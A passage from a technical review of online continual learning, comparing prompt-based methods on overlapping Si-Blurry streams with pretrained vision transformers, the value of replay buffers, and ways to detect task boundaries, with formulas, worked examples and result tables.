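Gradual change reduced the loss of plasticity but didn't eliminate it, so "artefact" is too strong a word for this result. Some real changes are also abrupt, such as a robot's move to a new environment. For these, the 2026 paper recommends its interpolation and sampling methods, which would create a gradual transition artificially. According to the blog post, two simpler measures also reduce the problem substantially: layer normalisation, which keeps a network's activations on a steady scale, and weight decay, which keeps its weights small.

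## Random overlap and pretrained models: Si-Blurry, 2023 to 2026

Almost all the networks described so far started from random weights. In 2023, research on overlapping streams began to move to large vision models already trained on millions of photographs. The usual test for them is Si-Blurry (stochastic incremental blurry), the random version of i-Blurry that Moon and colleagues introduced that year.

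### How Si-Blurry makes the overlap irregular

Two ratios control the stream. The disjoint class ratio is the share of classes that appear in only one task. The blurry sample ratio is the share of the other classes' examples that the experimenter shuffles across tasks. The usual settings are 50% and 10%, with five tasks.

1. Split the classes at random into disjoint and blurry ones.
2. Give each class a home task at random, without keeping the number of classes per task equal.
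3. Take 10% of the examples of every blurry class, pool them, and scatter the pool over all the tasks.

Suppose a dataset has ten classes of 1,000 images each, five disjoint and five blurry. Each blurry class contributes 100 images to a pool of 500, and every task gets 100 images back, 20 from each blurry class. One possible draw looks like this.

| Task | Disjoint classes | Blurry classes at home | Images | Images from other tasks' classes | M within the task |
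|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3,000 | 80 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1,100 | 100 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1,900 | 60 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2,900 | 60 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1,100 | 100 | 9.1 |

The largest task is almost three times the size of the smallest. Task 1 introduces seven of the ten classes and task 3 introduces none. In task 2, one class has 1,000 images and five others have 20 each.

The blurry sample ratio differs from the blur level M. Only half of the classes contribute to the pool, and a fifth of the pooled images return to their home task, so M is 4 over the whole stream, slightly less than the 5 of i-Blurry-50-10.

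Moon and colleagues tested whether the irregularity matters by running three methods on both streams with CIFAR-100. With K = 2,000, CLIB ended at 72.1% and their own method, MVP, at 84.4% on both streams. DualPrompt, which had no buffer, fell from 64.9% on i-Blurry to 56.8% on Si-Blurry, with eight points between its best and worst runs. A buffer probably reduces the effect of uneven arrivals, but the evidence is weak because the comparison includes only one method without a buffer.

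### Why the model arrives pretrained

These experiments usually use a Vision Transformer called ViT-B/16. It cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and passes the tokens through twelve layers that combine information across them. An extra token collects the information that the classifier uses.

A prompt is a short series of learned vectors fed into the model along with the image's tokens. Training adjusts only the prompt and the classifier, leaving the model's 86 million weights frozen. In a common variant, prefix tuning, the learned vectors enter only at the attention step of certain layers. Adapters and LoRA serve the same purpose. An adapter is a small trainable network inserted into a layer, and LoRA adds a trainable low-rank correction to a weight matrix.

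*Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the reasons for this design. A network trained from scratch that sees each image once performs poorly at first, generalises badly and forgets a lot. A frozen pretrained model begins with useful features and can't lose them, so forgetting can only affect the prompts and the classifier.

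Forgetting can still be severe in this setting. In Moon and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, training the whole model on the stream gave a final accuracy of 10.4%, and training only a classifier on the frozen features gave 23.1%. A lower learning rate for the model's body can also protect the features. In a 2026 comparison, training the whole model gave 62.1% when the body's learning rate was 100 times smaller than the classifier's.

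*MePo* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a single pass over the data from the effect of overlap. It compared prompt methods on disjoint tasks with many passes, disjoint tasks with one pass, and Si-Blurry, using ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. For the older prompt methods, L2P and DualPrompt, most of the drop in performance came from the single pass.

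### Prompts and masks: MVP, 2023

L2P and DualPrompt keep a pool of prompts, each with a learned vector called a key. The frozen model first processes the image without a prompt, and the method then picks the prompt whose key best matches the resulting features. Different prompts are meant for different kinds of images.

MVP (Mask and Visual Prompt tuning) gives each prompt a learned mask. The mask multiplies the class scores so that training with a prompt concentrates on the classes that go with it. Moon and colleagues found that the keys tend to converge on a single point, which makes the choice of prompt meaningless, so they added a loss that pushes the keys apart and moves a key less the more often the method has chosen it.

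Two more parts of MVP deal with unequal class sizes. One gives extra weight to examples that the rest of the batch overrides. For each example, MVP compares its gradient on its own class's weights with the average gradient on those weights over the batch. If $d_i$ is the cosine distance between the two and $\ell_i$ the example's loss, the extra loss over a batch of B examples is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_i d_i^{\,2}\,\ell_i .$$

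Suppose a batch holds one heron and 31 images of other birds. The 31 all push the heron class's score down, so the heron's gradient points against the average gradient, at a distance of perhaps 1.2 from it. For an image from a class with many images in the batch, the distance might be 0.2. MVP weights each image's loss by the square of its distance, here 1.44 and 0.04, and averages the result with the ordinary loss. The final weights are 1.22 and 0.52, so the heron counts more than twice as much as an image from the common class.

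The other part rescales features to lower the loss on examples that already match their class well, so the network learns less from them.

MVP needs no boundary signal, and its buffer is optional. Without a buffer, its four additions to DualPrompt raised final accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 56.8% to 62.6%. Giving DualPrompt a buffer of K = 2,000 instead raised accuracy to 80.7%, a gain about four times as large.

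### Preparing the model before the stream starts

Prompts usually start from random values, and a single pass over the stream leaves little time to train them. Kang and colleagues' method, MISA (Mask and Initial Session Adaption), first trains the prompts on the data used to pretrain the frozen model. It then discards the classifier trained in this step and keeps only the prompts for the stream.

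The warm-up also prepares the prompts for later interference. It divides the pretraining data into a large main part and a smaller part that stands in for future tasks. If p denotes the prompts, MISA minimises

$$L_{\text{main}}(p+\delta), \qquad \delta = -\rho\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{other}}(p)}{\|\nabla L_{\text{other}}(p)\|},$$

where the constant ρ sets the size of the step δ. That step is the one training would take to learn the other data, so the prompts must still work on the main data after a move towards something else. MIR takes a similar trial step during the stream, whereas MISA takes it beforehand.

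During the stream, MISA masks the scores of all classes absent from the current batch, as ER-ACE does for incoming examples. ER-ACE relies on its buffer to tell new classes from old ones, but MISA without a buffer can rely only on its frozen features. This fits Kang and colleagues' observation that the mask alone doesn't work for networks trained from scratch. The mask needs only the batch's labels, so it requires no task boundary, although MISA also allows a version that keeps the scores of every class in the session.

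With no buffer, MISA ended at 81.0% on CIFAR-100, more than 18 points above MVP.

MePo (Meta Post-Refinement) goes further and adjusts the whole model before the stream begins, again with pretraining data.

1. Sample some classes and divide them into a sequence of practice tasks, holding back part of each class's images.
2. Train the model on these tasks one after another.
3. Train it on the held-back images of all the tasks together.
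4. Move the original weights part of the way towards the result, and start again with new classes.

If θ are the original weights and $\hat\theta$ those after part 3, the update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta(\hat\theta - \theta)$, with η between 0 and 1. Repeating it favours weights from which sequential training does little lasting harm. The procedure uses 0.15% as much data as the original pretraining, and the same refined model can be used for any later stream.

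MePo also stores a covariance matrix, which describes how the average features of the pretraining classes spread in different directions. Small, unbalanced batches distort that spread, so during the stream it transforms each batch's features to match the stored covariance, then mixes the transformed features with the originals.

MePo is added to other methods, so it has the same boundary requirements as the method it is added to. It raised MISA's final accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 80.8% to 84.0% with a model pretrained on labelled ImageNet-21K images, and from 67.4% to 76.0% with iBOT, a model pretrained on the same collection without labels. But with a model trained further on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, MePo reduced DualPrompt's final accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 67.2% to 58.0%.

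### Sending each image to an expert

*FlyPrompt* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, February 2026) trains a separate prompt, or "expert", for each task, but replaces the learned keys with a calculation that needs no gradient descent. At test time, a router selects the expert for each image.

The router multiplies the frozen model's features h by a fixed random matrix R, which expands them from 768 numbers to 10,000, and sets the negative ones to zero. This tends to make different groups of images easier to separate with a linear rule. Yan and colleagues took the idea from the fruit fly's olfactory system, where a few types of neuron connect almost at random to a far larger population. If Φ contains a batch's expanded features and C marks the current task for each image, the method keeps two running sums and solves for the router U when it needs one:

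$$G \leftarrow G + \Phi^\top\Phi, \qquad Q \leftarrow Q + \Phi^\top C, \qquad U = (G+\lambda I)^{-1}Q .$$

Multiplying a test image's expanded features by U gives one score per expert, and the router selects the expert with the highest score. The constant λ keeps the solution stable. Later data add to the sums without overwriting anything, so the router doesn't forget.

For each expert, FlyPrompt also keeps two averaged copies of the classifier, one averaged over about 10 batches and the other over about 100. It updates these copies only during that expert's task, so they preserve the classifier roughly as it was when the task ended, whereas the teacher in momentum distillation keeps changing. For a test image, FlyPrompt scores each class by the highest probability it gets from the classifier or either copy, then picks the class with the highest score. If the three give "heron" 0.2, 0.5 and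 0.7, and "stork" 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the answer is "heron", with 0.7 against 0.6.

This design needs a boundary signal during training, because C and the choice of expert both require the current task's number, but it doesn't need a task label at test time. It stores no images, but the matrix G has 100 million entries, more than the model has weights. G takes 400 megabytes in standard precision, while a buffer of 2,000 CIFAR images takes about 6 megabytes.

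In September 2026, Yan, Zhou and colleagues extended the method as FlyGCL in *Brain-inspired hierarchical modularity for general continual learning*. The experts can now be prompts, adapters or LoRA modules. For image classification, FlyGCL also repeats the calculation on the same expanded features, with class labels in place of task numbers. The resulting class scores supplement those of the chosen expert, with a weight proportional to $(t/T)^2$ after $t$ of $T$ tasks. With five tasks, the weight after the first is 4% of its final value.

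The formula requires T, but a learner on an open-ended stream doesn't know how long the stream will last. FlyGCL also links experts to tasks, though Yan and colleagues note in a simulation of smell learning that the learner could instead switch experts after a fixed number of examples.

### Is choosing among prompts necessary?

*Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?*, from April 2026, questions whether different images need different prompts. It counts the prompts that L2P, MVP and MISA choose for each class of CIFAR-100. In L2P and MVP, the choice depends little on the class. MISA separates the prompts slightly better but rarely uses some of them. Even DualPrompt, which is trained with task labels, selects the right task's prompt for fewer than half of the test images.

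The next experiment changes only the method's selection rule. It runs MISA without the warm-up or a buffer on Si-Blurry CIFAR-100.

| Prompts per layer | How the method chooses | Trained parameters | Anytime accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Best-matching key | 560,000 | 79.9 | 82.1 |
| 10 | At random | 553,000 | 79.8 | 81.9 |
| 1 | No choice | 138,000 | 81.1 | 82.4 |

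The differences are smaller than the spread between runs, which is about two points. A single prompt therefore does no worse with a quarter of the parameters, but the table doesn't show that it does better. Choosing prompts at random trains each one on a mixture of all classes, so the ten prompts probably serve much the same function.

The paper's own method, SinglePrompt, puts one prompt into each of the model's first five layers and concentrates on the classifier. It applies MISA's batch mask and scores each class by the cosine of the angle between the image's features and the class's weights, divided by 0.1. Ordinary scores favor recent classes because their weight vectors are longer, and using the cosine removes this advantage. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.8 with an early class whose weights have length 0.5, and 0.6 with a late class whose weights have length 1. For features of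 length 1, the ordinary scores are 0.4 and 0.6, so the model picks the late class. The cosine scores are 8 and 6, so the model picks the early class and assigns it a probability of 88%.

SinglePrompt ended at 87.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100. With ordinary scores it reached 82.4%. Without the batch mask it dropped to 51.8%, and forgetting rose from 5.9 to 48.2 points. Leaving out prompt selection also halves the computation, because the model no longer needs a separate pass over each image to choose a prompt.

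FlyPrompt's results are more favorable to selection, at least with a better router. On CIFAR-100, the router raises FlyPrompt's accuracy from 83.8% to 86.8% with the model trained on ImageNet-21K labels, and from 68.7% to 80.4% with the model trained further on ImageNet-1K. The April paper tested learned keys, not a router of this kind, and its main results use a single pretrained model. It is unclear whether one prompt would work as well on the other models.

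Yan and colleagues' February comparison includes another simple competitor, an online version of RanPAC, which uses random expansion and the closed-form solution to classify images directly, with no experts. On the model with further ImageNet-1K training, RanPAC's final accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 79.5%, within a point of FlyPrompt's, but its anytime accuracy was almost nine points lower. Its final accuracy varied by 0.2 points between runs, compared with 3.5 for FlyPrompt. RanPAC uses frozen features and running sums, so its final classifier doesn't depend on the order of the images or on how blurred the stream is.

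### What each method requires, and the latest results

| Method | Preparation before the stream | Trained on the stream | Kept besides the model | Needs to know when tasks change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVP | None | Prompts, keys, masks, classifier | Optional buffer | No |
| MISA | Prompts, on pretraining data | Prompts, keys, classifier | Optional buffer | No, with the batch mask |
| MePo | Whole model, on pretraining data | Same as the method it joins | Covariance matrix | Same as the method it joins |
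| FlyPrompt | None | One prompt per task, classifier | Router sums, averaged classifiers | Yes, in training |
| SinglePrompt | None | One prompt in each of five layers, classifier | Optional buffer | No |
| FlyGCL | None | One expert per task, classifier | Router and class sums, averaged classifiers | Yes, in training, and the number of tasks |

The next table gives final accuracy in percent on Si-Blurry without a buffer. All the models are ViT-B/16. "Labels" means training on ImageNet-21K with labels, and "iBOT" means training on ImageNet-21K without them. CUB-200 contains photographs of 200 bird species. The MVP and MISA figures come from 2026 re-runs.

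| Method | CIFAR-100, labels | ImageNet-R, labels | CUB-200, labels | CIFAR-100, iBOT | ImageNet-R, iBOT | CUB-200, iBOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVP (2023) | 63.2 | 32.6 | 50.1 | 48.3 | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| MISA (2025) | 80.8 | 45.1 | 60.2 | 67.4 | 36.2 | 23.7 |
| MISA with MePo (2026) | 84.0 | 49.2 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 49.9 | 45.7 |
| FlyPrompt (February 2026) | 86.8 | 55.3 | 73.4 | 79.4 | 54.4 | 36.8 |
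| SinglePrompt (April 2026) | 87.5 | 58.9 | – | – | – | – |
| FlyGCL with adapters (September 2026) | 87.3 | 62.6 | 84.4 | 85.5 | 64.4 | 60.8 |

SinglePrompt's row is probably for the model trained with labels, judging by its baseline figures. SinglePrompt matches FlyGCL on CIFAR-100 without using any experts. FlyGCL's lead on ImageNet-R depends on the type of expert, since its prompt version scores 59.6%, less than a point above SinglePrompt. The same version scores 84.9% on CUB-200, 11.5 points above FlyPrompt. FlyGCL's main addition for images is the class scores from the closed-form calculation, which probably account for much of that gain.

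FlyGCL has also been the most widely tested method. On four sets of robot-manipulation tasks with overlapping streams, its final success rates ranged from 79.1% to 94.5%, at least 49.5 percentage points above the best competing method without a replay buffer. Yan and colleagues also ran experience replay on these tasks but left it out of that comparison.

### Overlap matters less as forgetting falls

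Two of these papers varied the share of disjoint classes on CIFAR-100. Every row shows final accuracy on all 100 classes, in percent, for training without a buffer.

| Disjoint classes | DualPrompt | MVP | MISA | SinglePrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.3 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 88.2 |
| 50% | 56.8 | 62.6 | 81.0 | 87.5 |
| 100% | 48.7 | 53.4 | 80.5 | 86.9 |

MVP scores 20 points higher on a fully blurry stream than on a fully disjoint one, while SinglePrompt scores only about one point higher. The 2023 figures for the fully blurry stream have standard deviations above eight points, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Seeing a class again helps a learner that would otherwise forget it, so SinglePrompt, which forgets little, has little to gain.

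Moon and colleagues also varied the blurry sample ratio, but the results are less informative. MVP's final accuracy hardly changed when the ratio rose from 10% to 30%. Its reported results at 50% are identical to DualPrompt's at 30%, including the standard deviations, so at least one of the two sets must be a mistake.

### Does a buffer still help?

The April 2026 paper lists older replay methods beside prompt methods, all with the same type of pretrained model and the same Si-Blurry settings. Final accuracy is in percent.

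| Method | CIFAR-100, K = 0 | K = 500 | K = 2,000 | TinyImageNet, K = 0 | K = 500 | K = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | – | 60.7 | 71.8 | – | 40.6 | 55.1 |
| DER++ | – | 65.6 | 65.7 | – | 46.0 | 56.8 |
| CLIB | – | 67.2 | 72.1 | – | 49.0 | 56.9 |
| ER-ACE | – | 72.1 | 74.8 | – | 56.8 | 58.4 |
| MVP | 62.6 | 79.3 | 84.4 | 52.8 | 65.2 | 74.3 |
| MISA | 81.0 | 82.3 | 85.3 | 74.8 | 69.9 | 76.4 |
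| SinglePrompt | 87.5 | 85.6 | 88.3 | 82.9 | 74.5 | 81.7 |

MISA and SinglePrompt with no buffer beat all four older replay methods with 2,000 stored images. MVP without a buffer beats ER at K = 500 but loses to ER-ACE. These rows compare whole methods, so they don't isolate the effect of replay. Moon and colleagues ran ER on a frozen model, so it probably trained little more than the classifier, without prompts or a mask.

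The older figures may also be too low. Those for ER and CLIB are identical to Moon and colleagues' 2023 results, and later work has reported much higher scores for other baselines from that paper. For example, L2P scored 41.6% on CIFAR-100 in the 2023 paper and 79.1% in Yan and colleagues' February 2026 re-run with the same stream settings. Sun and colleagues concluded from their own strong version of L2P that progress in the field had been limited. ER re-run with a batch mask and a trained prompt would be a fairer baseline.

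It is safer to compare each method with and without a buffer. A buffer of K = 500 adds 16.7 points to MVP on CIFAR-100, 12.4 on TinyImageNet and 12.2 on ImageNet-R. With K = 2,000, the gains are about 22 points on the first two datasets and 18.6 on ImageNet-R. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) re-ran MVP in *LargeMonitor*, which introduces a method for detecting changes in the stream, and found slightly smaller gains of 10 to 16 points with K = 500 and 16 to 19 with K = 2,000.

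SinglePrompt gains almost nothing from replaying 2,000 stored images and loses accuracy with 500, by 1.9 points on CIFAR-100, 5.4 on ImageNet-R and 8.4 on TinyImageNet. The batch mask may explain both these results and MVP's large gains from replay. MVP lacks the mask, so training on incoming classes keeps lowering the scores of absent ones, and replay corrects this. SinglePrompt's mask already prevents most of it, but when replayed images join a batch, the mask lets their classes compete again. With 500 stored images on TinyImageNet, each old class then depends on two or three of them, which the network sees repeatedly and may overfit. The April paper doesn't test this explanation.

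For image classification with a strong pretrained model, a small buffer is no longer necessary and can do harm. The methods still depend on old data, however. MISA and MePo reuse the pretraining data, and all these methods rely on what the frozen model learned from it.

### What the pretraining data already cover

These models have already seen some of the test classes during pretraining. All the classes in ImageNet-R and TinyImageNet come from ImageNet, so a model trained on ImageNet-21K labels has seen labelled photographs of them before it meets them in the stream, though ImageNet-R shows its 200 classes in other styles. Many of CIFAR-100's classes, which are everyday categories such as apples and bicycles, are also in ImageNet-21K.

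RanPAC can help gauge the effect because it leaves the model's features unchanged. Further training the model on ImageNet-1K, which includes every ImageNet-R class, raised RanPAC's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 47.3% to 54.8%, while its accuracy on CIFAR-100 went from 79.9% to 79.5%. FlyGCL with adapters showed the same pattern, rising from 62.6% to 71.0% on ImageNet-R and barely changing on CIFAR-100. The two models may differ in other ways, but accuracy rose only on the dataset whose classes the extra training covered, which suggests that prior exposure caused the gain.

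The labels used in pretraining matter as well as the images. MISA's score on the bird photographs falls from 60.2% to 23.7% when iBOT, which learned without labels, replaces the model trained with them, even though both learned from ImageNet-21K.

Sun and colleagues also tested MePo on chest X-rays and traffic signs, which have little in common with most ImageNet photographs, and found that it still improved the methods it was added to. Settling the replay question for unfamiliar images would require comparing K = 0 with K = 500 and K = 2,000 on such data, or pretraining a model without the test classes.

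## Detecting boundaries from the data, and whether it helps

At each task boundary, FlyPrompt starts a new expert and EWC saves a snapshot of its weights. If nobody marks the boundaries, the learner can try to infer them from the stream. Researchers used the training loss for this in 2018 and, by 2026, the features of large pretrained models. It is harder to establish whether the inferred boundaries improve the learner's accuracy.

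### Consolidating when the loss is flat

Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars (2018), in *Task-Free Continual Learning*, adapted a relative of EWC called Memory Aware Synapses (MAS). Like EWC, MAS ties each weight to a stored value with a spring, but the stiffness comes from the network's output F instead of its likelihood. Over N examples, weight $\theta_i$ gets the importance

$$\Omega_i = \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left\|\frac{\partial F(x_k)}{\partial\theta_i}\right\| ,$$

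which is large if a small change to the weight would change the output a lot. The original MAS computes this at the end of each task. The online version computes it when the training loss is low and steady, on the reasoning that the network has then learned something worth protecting. At each step it receives a few consecutive examples and does the following.

1. Take several gradient steps on the new examples and the buffer together, with the penalty for moving important weights.
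2. Add the loss from the first of those steps to a sliding window of five losses.
3. If the window's mean and variance are both below fixed thresholds, treat this as a plateau. Recompute the importance values from the buffer, average them with the earlier ones, store the current weights as the new anchor, and record the window's mean and standard deviation.
4. Ignore further plateaus until the window's mean rises above the recorded mean plus one standard deviation, which counts as a peak.
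5. Keep the K examples with the highest loss, out of the buffer and the new examples.

Detecting a plateau finds a good moment to consolidate rather than the boundary itself. This is an advantage for a snapshot method because the plateau comes before the data change. A boundary detector can respond only after the change, when training has already begun to move the weights that the snapshot should preserve.

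The hard-example buffer tends to collect mislabelled examples. If the thresholds are too low, the learner never consolidates, and if they are too high, it consolidates so often that it protects half-learned weights and slows down. Aljundi and colleagues found that the mean threshold can be fairly high as long as the variance threshold is low.

### A sudden change and a gradual one

Suppose, for example, that a drone is learning to choose among three steering directions, with a threshold of 0.5 for the mean loss. The loss starts near 1.1, the value for random guessing, and falls. When the window's mean reaches 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the learner consolidates. The loss then falls to 0.2 and levels off. When the drone enters a corridor with different walls, the loss jumps to 1.0. This counts as a peak because it is far above 0.50, the sum of the earlier mean and standard deviation,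 so the learner can consolidate again once the loss has come back down.

Suppose instead that the walls change slightly with every frame. The network learns each small change, and the loss stays between 0.2 and 0.3 without ever returning to 0.50. The learner therefore never consolidates again, even if the last walls look nothing like the first. The penalty keeps pulling the weights towards their values at the first plateau and does not protect anything learned since. A faster drift could hold the loss above 0.5 throughout, in which case the learner would never consolidate at all.

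### Faces on television and drones in corridors

In the first application, a network learned to tell actors apart from television episodes shown in order. An annotator indicated only whether two consecutive face tracks showed the same person. On six episodes of *The Big Bang Theory*, with K = 100, online training without the importance penalty raised accuracy by about 20% over the starting point, but accuracy began to decline after the third episode. With the penalty, accuracy kept improving and ended level with that of a network trained once on the same tracks in shuffled order. Many passes over the shuffled tracks gave only 8% more. On *Breaking Bad*, where lighting and locations vary more, the penalty as much as doubled accuracy.

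Aljundi and colleagues also tried a version without an annotator, using the fact that two faces in one frame belong to different people. In this version, the penalty gave no advantage on *The Big Bang Theory* until the sixth episode. Only the first and last episodes had many usable frames.

The second application was collision avoidance. A simulated drone flew through ten corridors in about 20 minutes, producing about 10,000 frames, while a network learned to imitate a controller that steered by laser range finder. At the end, accuracy over all ten corridors was 80% with the penalty and 70% without it. The penalty could only protect what the network had already learned. In some corridors the correct action was the same in nearly all the frames, and the network learned little there until the researchers made the buffer hold each action equally often.

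These results show that the whole system works, but not that plateaus are the right moments to consolidate. Aljundi and colleagues did not compare their rule with consolidating at the true corridor changes or every few hundred steps. In one of their experiments, a real robot driving around a single small, unchanging arena also learned to avoid collisions faster with the penalty, which suggests that the timing may matter little. They take this result as support for the name "task-free". It also means that some of the benefit comes from steadying the weights in general, even when there is no boundary to find. However, they report that the benefit shrinks as the stream gets closer to shuffled data, and that the penalty can slow learning when new data are more informative than old.

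Online-LoRA (Yuan et al., 2025) still uses the plateau rule, freezing its current low-rank module and starting a new one when the loss plateaus.

### Watching the inputs instead

Loss depends on the labels and on how far training has progressed. Modelling the inputs instead removes the dependence on labels. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Gaussian Mixture Replay*, Pfülb and Gepperth (2021) fit a mixture of Gaussians to the images. They use it to generate old examples for replay and to measure how probable a new batch is. They signal a boundary when the log-likelihood of incoming batches stays below 80% of its running average for more than ten tests. At least 500 training iterations must pass before the next signal.

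Pfülb and Gepperth tested the rule on ten classes arriving one at a time, with 200 passes over each. In ten repetitions, it detected the boundaries about ten iterations after each switch. This is close to the easiest possible case, because the classes change completely and the likelihood has plenty of time to settle. In their main experiments, they supplied the boundaries, so they didn't test how the detector affects accuracy.

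Whether the 80% threshold works also depends on how pixel values are scaled. Suppose the running average of the log-likelihood is 500, so the alarm level is 400. If the same 784-pixel images had values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every log-likelihood would be lower by 784 × ln 255, or about 4,344. The average would become −3,844 and the alarm level, at 80% of that, would be −3,075. Ordinary batches would then count as a drop, because the alarm level would be above the average. Setting the alarm level a fixed amount below the average would avoid this.

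This rule and the plateau rule both fail when the data change gradually, but for different reasons. If the log-likelihood drops suddenly from a running average of 500 to 300, it is well below the 80% threshold of 400 and stays there long enough to count as a boundary. If the same drop takes thousands of batches, the running average falls with it, and no batch comes close to the threshold.

Other signals have similar trade-offs. On digits with shuffled pixels, *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning* (2021) found that a network's uncertainty, which can be measured without labels, might mark boundaries more reliably than its loss. *Towards Continual, Online, Self-Supervised Depth* (2021) converts the distance between the current loss and recent losses into a probability that the task has changed, rather than a yes-or-no decision. This suits a blurry boundary better, but the method using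 it must be able to act on a probability. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) makes the more basic objection that, although a learner could detect gradual drift, a stream that drifts all the time has no tasks for a boundary to separate.

### LargeMonitor: a detector outside the learner

Signals from the learner itself change as it trains. LargeMonitor, from June 2026, therefore uses a separate, frozen vision model from the DINOv3 family. It compares the features of each batch with those of a window of recent images, typically 512. The similarity formula that Yuan and colleagues print works only if the batch and the window hold equally many images, although they make the window much larger. A version that works for any sizes is the cosine similarity between the two sets' covariance matrices, $\Sigma_t$ for the batch and $\Sigma_W$ for the window:

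$$c_t = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_t\Sigma_W)}{\|\Sigma_t\|\,\|\Sigma_W\|}.$$

One odd batch shouldn't set off an alarm, so the detector adds up the evidence. If m is the median of recent similarities and s their typical deviation from it, then

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + (m - c_t) - 0.5\,s\big),$$

and the detector declares a shift when $S_t$ exceeds $h\,s$. Take m = 0.90, s = 0.01 and h = 8, which puts the alarm level at 0.08. A fall in similarity to 0.80 adds 0.095 and triggers the alarm at once. A lasting fall to 0.88 adds 0.015 per batch and triggers it at the sixth. So the detector can catch a small change that persists, which the 80% rule would miss. A very slow one can still escape, since the window of recent images moves along with the stream.

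Yuan and colleagues report the detector's cumulative regret, which is zero for perfect detection and rises when detections are late or missed, but not the percentage of boundaries it finds. With a threshold of h = 4, regret was zero on disjoint ImageNet-Sketch tasks for all four sizes of vision model, but 10 to 20 on a Si-Blurry stream of TinyImageNet. With h = 8, regret fell to 0 or 1 on the Si-Blurry stream but rose to between 4 and 11 on the disjoint one. The detector can therefore be very accurate on overlapping tasks, but the best threshold depends on the stream, which undercuts the paper's claim that the detector needs no tuning for each dataset.

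On CORe50, where the classes stay the same and their appearance changes more subtly, only the largest vision model reached zero regret. It has 6.7 billion parameters, 78 times as many as the ViT-B/16 that Si-Blurry learners usually use.

### What MVP gains from detected boundaries

After each detected boundary, Yuan and colleagues changed the number of gradient updates that MVP makes per batch, then gradually returned it to normal. The table compares the results on Si-Blurry, in percent, with those of ordinary MVP.

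| Dataset | K | Anytime, MVP | With LargeMonitor | Final, MVP | With LargeMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 68.2 | 69.9 | 64.7 | 63.1 |
| | 500 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 80.7 | 79.7 |
| | 2,000 | 78.2 | 80.0 | 84.1 | 84.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 0 | 71.3 | 70.7 | 59.4 | 61.4 |
| | 500 | 77.6 | 78.2 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| | 2,000 | 80.9 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 0 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 31.7 | 34.0 |
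| | 500 | 46.5 | 49.2 | 43.6 | 44.0 |
| | 2,000 | 48.1 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 49.3 |

Anytime accuracy rises by 1.7 points on average and final accuracy by 0.5. The paper calls the improvements consistent, but accuracy falls in three of the eighteen comparisons. Its text also misattributes the ImageNet-R gains, the largest in the table, to TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the gains in anytime accuracy are smaller than the spread between runs. The effect is clear only on ImageNet-R, where anytime accuracy rises by about three points and the standard deviations are half a point or less when there is a buffer.

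Even that may not come from knowing the boundaries. Yuan and colleagues don't report the total number of updates in each run, and nothing in their procedure keeps it equal across runs. For example, a learner that sees CIFAR-100 in batches of 64, with three updates per batch, makes about 2,300 updates. If it doubles its update rate at each of four boundaries and gradually returns to normal over 100 batches, it makes 600 extra updates, about a quarter more. In a single pass through the data, the extra training alone could raise accuracy. A fair control would give ordinary MVP the same number of extra updates at evenly spaced times.

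LargeMonitor can also use a vision-language model to identify the kind of shift, such as new classes, a new visual style or corrupted images, and adjust MVP accordingly. On a stream that mixes these shifts, with K = 2,000, anytime accuracy rose from 80.5% to 82.1%, but final accuracy only from 82.1% to 82.2%. The adjustment also changes the number of updates, so the same doubt applies.

### FlyPrompt with a counter in place of boundaries

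In February 2026, Yan and colleagues tested whether boundaries help by removing them. Their "self-triggered" version starts a new expert after a fixed number of images, without detecting boundaries. They ran it for three methods on Si-Blurry CIFAR-100, without a buffer. These are the results, in percent, when both versions have as many experts as tasks.

| Method | Tasks | Anytime, at boundaries | Anytime, fixed count | Final, at boundaries | Final, fixed count |
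|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVP | 5 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| | 10 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 61.1 | 60.8 |
| | 20 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MISA | 5 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 80.8 | 81.7 |
| | 10 | 75.7 | 75.7 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| | 20 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 78.0 | 77.7 |
| FlyPrompt | 5 | 83.2 | 83.7 | 86.8 | 85.8 |
| | 10 | 77.7 | 77.0 | 84.9 | 84.0 |
| | 20 | 75.9 | 75.4 | 82.0 | 81.1 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the boundary signal offers "no measurable benefit". That is right for MVP and MISA but slightly too strong for FlyPrompt, the method that depends most on its experts. FlyPrompt's final accuracy is 0.8 to 1.0 points higher with true boundaries at all three task counts. If the five runs behind each figure are independent, the three differences together are about three and a half standard errors from zero.

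The benefit is small, though, and choosing a better number of experts can sometimes match it. On the stream of 20 tasks, ten experts trained on 5,000 images each reached 82.2%, as good as 20 experts with true boundaries. On the ten-task stream, five experts came within a quarter of a point. The five-task stream was the only one where every fixed number of experts fell at least a point short. These results come from streams in which half of the classes recur. If the tasks were fully disjoint, an expert that straddled a boundary would train on two unrelated sets of classes, so knowing the boundaries might help more.

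### Two uses of the same signal

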